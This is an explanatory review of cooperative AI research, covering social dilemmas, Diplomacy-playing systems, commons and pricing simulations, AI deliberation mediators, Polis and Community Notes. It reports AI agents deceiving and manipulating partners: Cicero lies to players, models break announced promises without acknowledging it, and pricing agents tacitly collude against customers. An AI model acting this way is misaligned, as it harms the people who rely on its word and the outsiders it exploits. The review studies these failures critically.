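In a crisis, both sides are usually better off if neither attacks, but each may fear that the other will strike first. Cooperative AI deals with situations like this, in which everyone could gain by working together but something gets in the way. The 2021 agenda's single sentence on cooperation cites *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which defines the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It divides the necessary skills into four parts and illustrates them with self-driving cars:

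- Understanding what others want, believe and can do. For example, a car should recognize that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- Communication, such as warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
- Commitment, which means making promises that others can rely on. A driver may let another car cut across only if it is sure to keep moving and not stay in the lane.
- Institutions, meaning rules and organizations that help many parties at once, such as road tolls that rise with congestion.

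### Why two sensible players can both lose

Suppose two companies fish in the same lake, and each can either hold back or overfish. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 0, B earns 3 |
| A overfishes | A earns 3, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by overfishing and 2 by holding back. If B overfishes, A earns 1 by overfishing and nothing by holding back. Overfishing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore overfish and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 2 if both had held back. Game theorists call this kind of situation a social dilemma, and this version is the prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is called "cooperating" and overfishing is called "defecting".

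Repeating the game can change the best choice. Suppose that after each season there is an 80% chance of another, so the companies fish for five seasons on average. If both always hold back, each can expect to earn 10. If A overfishes in the first season and B responds by overfishing from then on, A can expect only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. A does better by holding back as long as the chance of another season is above 50%, but only if B would hold back too. If B overfishes every season regardless, A should do the same.

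A binding contract works even for a single season. If the companies agree that whoever overfishes pays the other 2, A earns 2 by holding back and 1 by overfishing, whatever B does.

### Playing with strangers

An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may fail to cooperate with others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 tests for this problem in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents first train in a simulated world, then are tested there with unfamiliar agents.

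The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams built agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and allying two villages against raiders, without knowing the exact scenarios of the final. The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible. Only five did significantly better than a simple comparison agent. Scores typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion or negotiation.

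All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests that these participants had tuned their agents to particular situations. This finding may stay relevant for longer than the scores.

### Cicero and the value of a promise

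Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. They need allies to do well, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an online league. Meta reports in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

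Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chose Cicero's move and the move it should encourage its partner to make. The language model turned this plan into a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or bad for Cicero's position.

Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make Cicero honest by basing its messages on the move it intended to make that turn. But Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message, and its earlier promises did not bind it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that its message filters could also keep it from revealing an attack.

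Park, Goldstein, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI Deception* that Cicero had become an expert liar. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another game, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

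In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and human players broke promises. They ran 24 games of Diplomacy between Cicero and people who knew that an AI was playing, and Cicero won 20. A program that compared messages with moves flagged broken promises in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected that 14% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7% of messages from other people.

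About half of the program's alarms were wrong, and it checked only promises about specific moves, so it would have missed a false offer of an alliance. Its results are compatible with the examples from Park and colleagues. Cicero probably broke fewer specific promises than people did, but it also deceived some players in ways that helped it win. Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" may be fair in comparison with human Diplomacy players, but that is too low a standard for an AI that negotiates a ceasefire.

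Cicero is also a weaker example of cooperation than its results suggest, because it hardly needed to talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied what the copies could say to each other. Playing France instead of Russia gave a copy 2.8 more territories, while sending the most useful kind of message instead of random ones gave it only about 0.2 more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cicero also succeeded in only 11% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21% when people tried to persuade each other.

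Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that they broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often. These figures aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on six simple games in which players announce a move before choosing one privately. The models departed from the announced move in about 57% of cases, and most models did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The 57% figure overstates how often they betrayed anyone, because some departures benefited everyone and the researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones a model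 might never have chosen to make.

### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests whether agents can avoid using up a shared resource. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons.

Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month forever. If each catches 12, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. The next month 20 tons remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

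*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on this and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never managed it. Discussion among the agents reduced overuse by 21%, and a reminder to consider what would happen if everyone took as much also helped. The researchers concluded that most models failed to work out the long-term effects of their choices, so these results may reflect the models' foresight more than their willingness to share.

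Cooperation was also fragile. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%. *Social Priors* (2026) found a larger effect using models trained to be antisocial. Groups of five ordinary agents lasted all 12 months in each of five runs. When one of the five agents was antisocial, none of 15 runs lasted that long, and the average run lasted under four months.

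Real fishing communities have rules and penalties for people like this. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own by proposing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. The simulation enforced the laws that passed. Each agent also needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game.

When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of groups that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This is weak evidence, because Rehm made six such comparisons and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for that. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, making laws raised survival only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing a member, but across all the main games they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim.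 A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival in the harshest game to 27.5%, nearly always without agents removing anyone. The eight models were from 2025 and 2026, but the rules differ too much from the original GovSim for the results to show whether models have improved.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested six models on four social dilemmas, including one with the payoffs in the fishing example. When the models played a game only once, all the modern ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

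The researchers then changed the rules. In the table, 0% means that players earned as much as they would have if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows results from a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

| Change to the game | Share of the possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
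| New partners each round, with full records of past play | 23% | – |
| New partners each round, with simpler records | 32% | – |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximize their own points, and defecting in a single game does that, so the defection is not a sign of malice. But people will probably give similar instructions to agents that shop or negotiate for them.

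The results for reputation are more surprising, because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A market that relies on customer reviews might therefore work less well for AI agents than for people.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". If agents like these negotiated for two companies, both companies might gain, but the choice of model could determine which gained more.

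### When cooperation hurts outsiders

The main objection to cooperative AI is that the skills agents use to cooperate can also help a group gain by harming others. If the two companies in the example sell phones, and "holding back" means keeping prices high, their cooperation is a cartel. Repetition helps keep the cartel stable in the same way, because a company that undercuts its rival today gives up high profits later.

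*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists three main ways groups of AI systems can go wrong: conflict, failures to coordinate, and collusion. Researchers have measured collusion in simulated markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a common design, in which each firm's agent sets a price 300 times. The agent sees the other firms' past prices but can't send them messages.

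In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar agents that valued future profits highly kept prices above the competitive level. The study's measure of price elevation was 57% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Collusion weakened when the agents differed, though a difference in model size alone had little effect. High prices can therefore arise without anyone at the competing firms having agreed to them, which could make it hard for regulators to prove wrongdoing.

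*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a market with five AI sellers and five AI buyers. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and they started sooner and went further under pressure to make more profit. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, but using several different models as sellers didn't always reduce it.

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem, along with exclusion and coercion. An agent that understands a partner's needs also understands its weaknesses, and a method that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. They argued that broad improvements in cooperation would still tend to help people overall. If everyone gets better at coercion, the gains partly cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, whereas gains in cooperation add up. They also noted that larger cooperative groups have historically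 done better than small predatory ones.

In the auction experiment, the sellers colluded even though the buyers were AI agents too, which counts against the first part of this reply. Giving everyone a capable agent may not protect consumers if sellers find it easier to organize than buyers do.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggested looking for skills that aid cooperation more than coercion, which seems more promising. A contract that requires everyone's consent is harder to use as a threat than a commitment one party can make alone. Trusted mediators and tools for verifying claims may favor honesty over deception. But consent within a group doesn't protect outsiders, since the members of a cartel also consent to their agreement.

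Researchers could deal with this by including outsiders in the score. In the phone example, the two companies together earn 2 more by keeping prices high. If customers lose 3 as a result, the total for everyone falls by 1, but a test that counts only the companies' profits would still give this outcome the highest score for cooperation.

### From games to markets and treaties

Games are probably a better guide to pricing than to diplomacy. A pricing agent in a real shop could get much the same inputs as one in a simulation, including past prices, sales and an instruction to make money. Such agents may soon be common. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint for shopping and merchant agents that Anthropic released in September 2026. But real markets have new competitors, customers who leave and laws against price-fixing, any of which could break up collusion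 that is stable in a simulation.

Small changes in wording can also matter more than the situation. In one of Rehm's tests, adding a single sentence to the instructions raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A model's cooperation score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will behave under a company's own instructions. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that the models do well at the prisoner's dilemma partly because their training data contains many discussions of it.

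To test whether scores carry over, researchers could rank several models by how much they collude in simulations, then randomly assign them to set prices in separate online markets, with limits to protect customers. If the ranking stayed about the same, the games would be useful for screening pricing agents. According to its title, a paper cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that cooperative profiles predict how well teams of AI agents do scientific work. But agents on a research team share a goal, so such a result might not apply to rival firms.

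Cooperation became a research area, as Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might, but most of these experiments study how AI agents treat each other. No states or firms took part, so the experiments provide no evidence that AI has helped them reach agreements. Experiments on AI that helps groups of people agree are closer to what the 2021 agenda suggested.

Firms could collect better evidence fairly easily. A company with hundreds of suppliers could give its buyers an AI adviser in a random half of their contract talks, then compare how often they reached a deal and whether both sides later renewed it. Major treaties are too rare and too varied for such a trial. Researchers would have to rely on negotiators' records, which might show that a proposal came from an AI but not whether the talks would have failed without it.

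## Experiments with AI mediators in group discussion

A mediator can sometimes settle a dispute by writing a text that both sides accept. Researchers have trained language models to write such texts for groups who disagree about politics.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early AI mediator built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote down their views on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 joint statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

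In one example, the model worked from three opinions on speed limits. One person wanted lower limits, another wanted them only in places such as built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. In the model's draft, the group called the current limits appropriate but asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speeding.

Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time. That is a fairly easy comparison, since the members had not been trying to write a compromise. More impressively, when a group was split at the start, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement in 41% of cases, though some agreed only weakly. To check that the drafts weren't just generally pleasant, Bakker and colleagues also secretly left out some people's opinions. Those people agreed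 with the drafts about half a point less on a seven-point scale.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described an improved system in the journal Science. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on how people reach agreement through fair discussion. It takes about 15 minutes per question:

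1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
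6. Each person privately criticizes the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose three people discuss whether their town should ban cars from its main street. The model drafts three statements and predicts these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
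|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who wants a ban | Ban cars | Try a ban on weekends | Widen the sidewalks |
| Ben, who opposes a ban | Widen the sidewalks | Try a ban on weekends | Ban cars |
| Cara, who is undecided | Try a ban on weekends | Widen the sidewalks | Ban cars |

If only first choices counted, the three statements would tie. The system's voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares them in pairs instead. The weekend trial wins because it beats each of the others 2 to 1. Ben and Cara prefer it to the full ban, and Ann and Cara prefer it to wider sidewalks. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins and ranks each chain by its weakest win. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all of them.

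The 2022 system averaged predicted scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can give extra influence to people who exaggerate how much they dislike an option. Rankings avoid this by ignoring strength of feeling, but they ignore it even when it is genuine, such as when the main street matters far more to Ben, who has a shop there, than to Ann.

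### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took minutes.

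The human mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence about skilled ones. The AI could also choose from many drafts. According to the 2026 article, the step that predicts and combines rankings did the most to make people endorse the statements. A person who wrote several drafts and used the same model to choose among them might do as well as the AI, but the experiment didn't test this.

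A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also reports higher ratings for perceived fairness, but its detailed results show no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in about two thirds of cases. To test whether people just like a text more after working on it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the criticisms. These participants also preferred the statements generated using their criticisms.

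### Changes of mind

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group that agrees with a position and the percentage that disagrees. A group of five split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60. In the three main experiments, the average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups.

Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But they also had no round of criticism and revision, so they may have thought less about each question. An exploratory analysis suggests that the missing round does not fully explain the result, because views converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won, even though those groups had no round of criticism either. People may therefore move closer together after any good joint statement, whether an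 AI or a person wrote it.

In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. From the wording, the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because the minority had more to criticize. Even so, participants' own views moved toward the majority on average.

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as a representative sample. Only 200 people were chosen to represent the UK population. They took part in a virtual citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people discuss public issues, over three one-hour sessions in 2023. Agreement rose as it had in the other experiments, and support for five of the nine positions shifted in a consistent direction:

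| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without AI, so some of these shifts may have come from simply thinking about the issues. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include.

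### AI in live discussions

Later researchers have mostly tested other designs instead of repeating the comparison with human mediators. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that joined a live chat. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among three charities, and their answers affected how the researchers donated $7,200.

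In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, neither of two AI facilitators significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But participation didn't become more equal, and the facilitator that summarized the discussion wrote more words than the three people in the group combined.

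AI may help more when group members know different things. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of three had to choose the best candidate, but no member started with all the relevant facts. When an AI facilitated the whole group, at least two members ended up knowing all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities in half of the 46 groups. Groups with no AI, or with an AI that helped members individually, did worse. The task is similar to the agenda's goal of building systems that raise crucial considerations, except that someone in the group already knows the crucial fact.

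People who haven't tried AI facilitation may be less keen on it than Parisi and colleagues' participants were. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, an effect known as the "AI penalty". This could make it hard to recruit a representative group, even if the AI writes well.

### Suggested messages and lists of statements

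AI can also improve a conversation without drafting a joint text. Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in each online argument about guns an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase their messages (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). For example, someone about to write "That's ridiculous" might get a version that first acknowledges the other person's fear of burglars. Users could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions.

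Their partners rated the conversation as better, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither side changed its position on policy. This suggests that AI can make a disagreement more civil without pushing either side to give in. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) studied similar help in groups that people could leave, and found that it can reduce people's tendency to sort themselves by opinion.

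*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that produces a short list of statements instead of one joint statement. The list represents a group's views in proportion to how common they are. If 100 people get a list of five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. A model looks for the statement whose 20 strongest supporters give it the highest minimum rating. The method assigns the statement to those 20 people, then repeats with the remaining 80.

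The theorem guarantees a kind of fairness. If any 20 people would all rate some statement at least 8 out of 10, even a statement nobody has written, then at least one of them gets a statement that they rate at least 8. When the method first assigns a statement to any of the 20, all of them are still available, so the model could choose the statement they all rate at least 8. It must therefore choose one that all 20 people who receive it rate at least 8, and those people include at least one of the original 20. The guarantee is limited because the other 19 may get statements they like less.

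The proof assumes that the model correctly predicts how anyone would rate any statement and always finds the best statement for a group. Real models can do neither reliably. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), therefore treats the drafting model as only approximately right. Its system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, drafts candidate statements in several ways and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters, so it still relies on GPT-4o to predict who would support each statement.

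### Agreeing on a text but not on a policy

People can accept a statement because it sounds reasonable and still want different policies. In the speed-limit example, two of the three people wanted lower limits in at least some places, but the draft called the current limits appropriate. All three could sign the draft and then vote differently on a new limit for the town center.

The Habermas Machine's results give this objection some support. In 67% of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over their original opinion as best expressing their view, but they reported moving closer to the group in only 30%. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that the researchers did not measure whether participants' attitudes toward each other improved, so participants may have agreed mostly on the wording.

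The main evidence against the objection is the 8-point rise in agreement, because the researchers measured it with separate questions about policy. But participants answered these questions right after the discussion, and no decision depended on their answers. Tessler and colleagues reasonably describe the statements as proposals for further discussion. Researchers could test them in that role by checking whether groups that start from such a statement later reach a real decision more often than groups that don't.

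*Habermolt* (2026) would let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would further weaken the connection between text and policy. People would not have to read, write or return to the discussion, but a representative's acceptance is only a prediction that the person would accept.

### How the drafter can steer the outcome

In the example about cars, suppose the model wrongly predicts that Ann prefers wider sidewalks to a weekend trial. Wider sidewalks then beat both other statements 2 to 1, so Ben's favorite wins. Ann can criticize it, but she may never see the weekend trial. The same thing happens if the model doesn't generate a statement proposing the weekend trial.

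Such mistakes may affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

The best evidence that AI facilitators steered groups comes from the charity experiment. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one AI facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. The analysis was exploratory and involved 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators, but differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even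 among that many (p < 0.001).

The Habermas Machine did better on this point. About 96% of its statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions, and groups whose statements leaned to one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. These tests checked for accidental bias in a system trained to please the whole group. They can't rule out deliberate steering by whoever runs such a system, and other experiments have found that AI can be very persuasive when it is set up to persuade.

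Participants can vote against a slanted draft, but they may be less critical if they think a machine is objective. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter described in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Participants in the 2024 study knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test the concern by randomly labeling the same statement as written by a person or an AI.

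Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predicted rankings so that they can correct them, which would help with honest mistakes. Ann would notice the error about the weekend trial in seconds.

### Compromises that hide a conflict

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine always ends with an agreed statement, so a group can't conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. Participants also never argue with each other directly. Palomo Hernández adds that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" and cared more about people being open to agreement than about reaching it.

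Tessler and colleagues reply that a joint statement can also record what the group disagrees about. That would answer much of the objection, but maximizing approval does not favor mentioning a disagreement if vaguer wording is more popular. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that statements for very large groups might become short and bland. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a similar result for groups that included AI agents as ordinary members. With some proportions of agents, the groups agreed strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions.

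In small groups, outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten, each producing a statement with the system. The system would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. People could read the statements at each stage and see where an objection had been dropped.

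Better wording can't resolve every conflict, because some are about power or money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes approaches based on deliberation for assuming away organized groups that compete for power. Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie about their opinions, but negotiators for companies or governments often have reason to.

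Ben could exploit the voting rule by pretending to prefer a full ban to a weekend trial. The ban would then beat the trial 2 to 1, the trial would beat wider sidewalks 2 to 1, and wider sidewalks would beat the ban 2 to 1. Instead of the trial winning outright, all three options would tie, including Ben's favorite and the full ban, which he likes least. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes sincere opinions, and they consider it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions are at stake.

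## Public use of AI tools for consensus-finding

Governments, social media companies and AI developers have used consensus-finding tools on real questions. The most widely used tools look for existing agreement, unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts compromises. They use a method called bridging, which ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree instead of by total support.

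### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an open-source website for public consultations. An organizer asks a question and supplies a first set of short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's.

The software places each participant on a map, close to people who voted the same way, and divides the map into two to five groups. This is a simple kind of machine learning that needs no language model. For each statement, Polis then estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies these estimates together. The nonprofit behind Polis gives the formula in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*:

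group-informed consensus = product over groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and keep the first few votes from counting too much.

Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements, and Polis divides them into groups of 90 and 10:

| | Agreements in the group of 90 | Agreements in the group of 10 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
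| Statement A | 85 | 1 | 86 | 86/92 × 2/12 = 0.16 |
| Statement B | 72 | 8 | 80 | 73/92 × 9/12 = 0.60 |

B ranks far above A, although more people agree with A. A small group can therefore block a statement that nearly everyone else supports. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If all 100 people counted as one group, A would score higher, with 0.85 to B's 0.79.

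The groups Polis identifies are less certain than reports on its consultations tend to suggest. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 of these consultations and recalculated the groups from the final votes. The number of groups matched what Polis had reported in only 70 of the 112 cases where a comparison was possible. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous groups, so the result can depend on the order of the votes. Gelauff doesn't consider the recalculated groups more correct, but advises organizers to do their own analysis once voting ends.

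Agreement is also fairly common on Polis, where about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. One reason may be that Polis normally prioritizes showing people statements that others agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. A software bug turned this prioritization off between March 2025 and July 2026. Comparing consultations before and during the bug could show how much of the agreement results from the prioritization.

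### The Community Notes model

Community Notes is a much larger use of bridging. Volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method, using the program's original name. The software predicts each rating as a sum:

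predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The last part is high when the rater and the note lean the same way. The software estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to state their politics. Only the note term counts as the note's helpfulness, because it represents the support that shared viewpoints can't explain.

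For example, suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note is rated helpful by 90% of the left and 30% of the right, or 78% of all raters. The second is rated helpful by 70% of each side. Assume left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, the constant is 0.5 and the rater terms are zero. The first note then gets a note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of −0.3. The second gets a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint of zero, so it ranks higher despite its lower total support.

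The software also pulls every note term toward zero, which keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. Unlike Polis, it places people on a continuous scale and doesn't have to sort them into groups.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X shows are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject that researchers have checked most closely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that a note reduces the further spread of a misleading post by 46% to 62%. Miller and colleagues run the program for X, but outside researchers produced these figures.

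Most Community Notes appear too late to have their full effect. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research which found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If the note then halves the remaining spread, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

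On 91% of posts where volunteers proposed a note, none reached the level of agreement required for it to be shown. The problem is worst on polarizing subjects. One advocacy group found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. This is a drawback of bridging, because a true note that one side dislikes fails the same test as a partisan one.

Notes also don't seem to improve the habits of the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. The accounts that X had publicly corrected did not post detectably less misleading material afterward.

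### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose Community Notes. Under the plan set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), both people and AI would write notes, but only people would rate them.

Within a year, AI was writing many of the notes. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of visible notes, according to Miller and colleagues. It finds posts that users have questioned, searches for evidence, drafts several notes and discards those that raters would probably reject. It also withdraws a note if its first ratings are bad.

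Two outside studies seem to disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

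The choice of posts probably explains part of this. X gives AI writers posts that users have already questioned, while people write about anything, which gave R Street's AI notes an advantage. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, people usually wrote first, and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher. Raters therefore seem to find AI notes somewhat better on average. These ratings don't directly measure accuracy, and the 97% figure comes from notes that people wrote.

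The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues are mostly right to describe AI's contribution as an addition to human work. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of visible notes in September 2026, people wrote at most 48% of the larger total, which is about 11% fewer notes per day than a year earlier.

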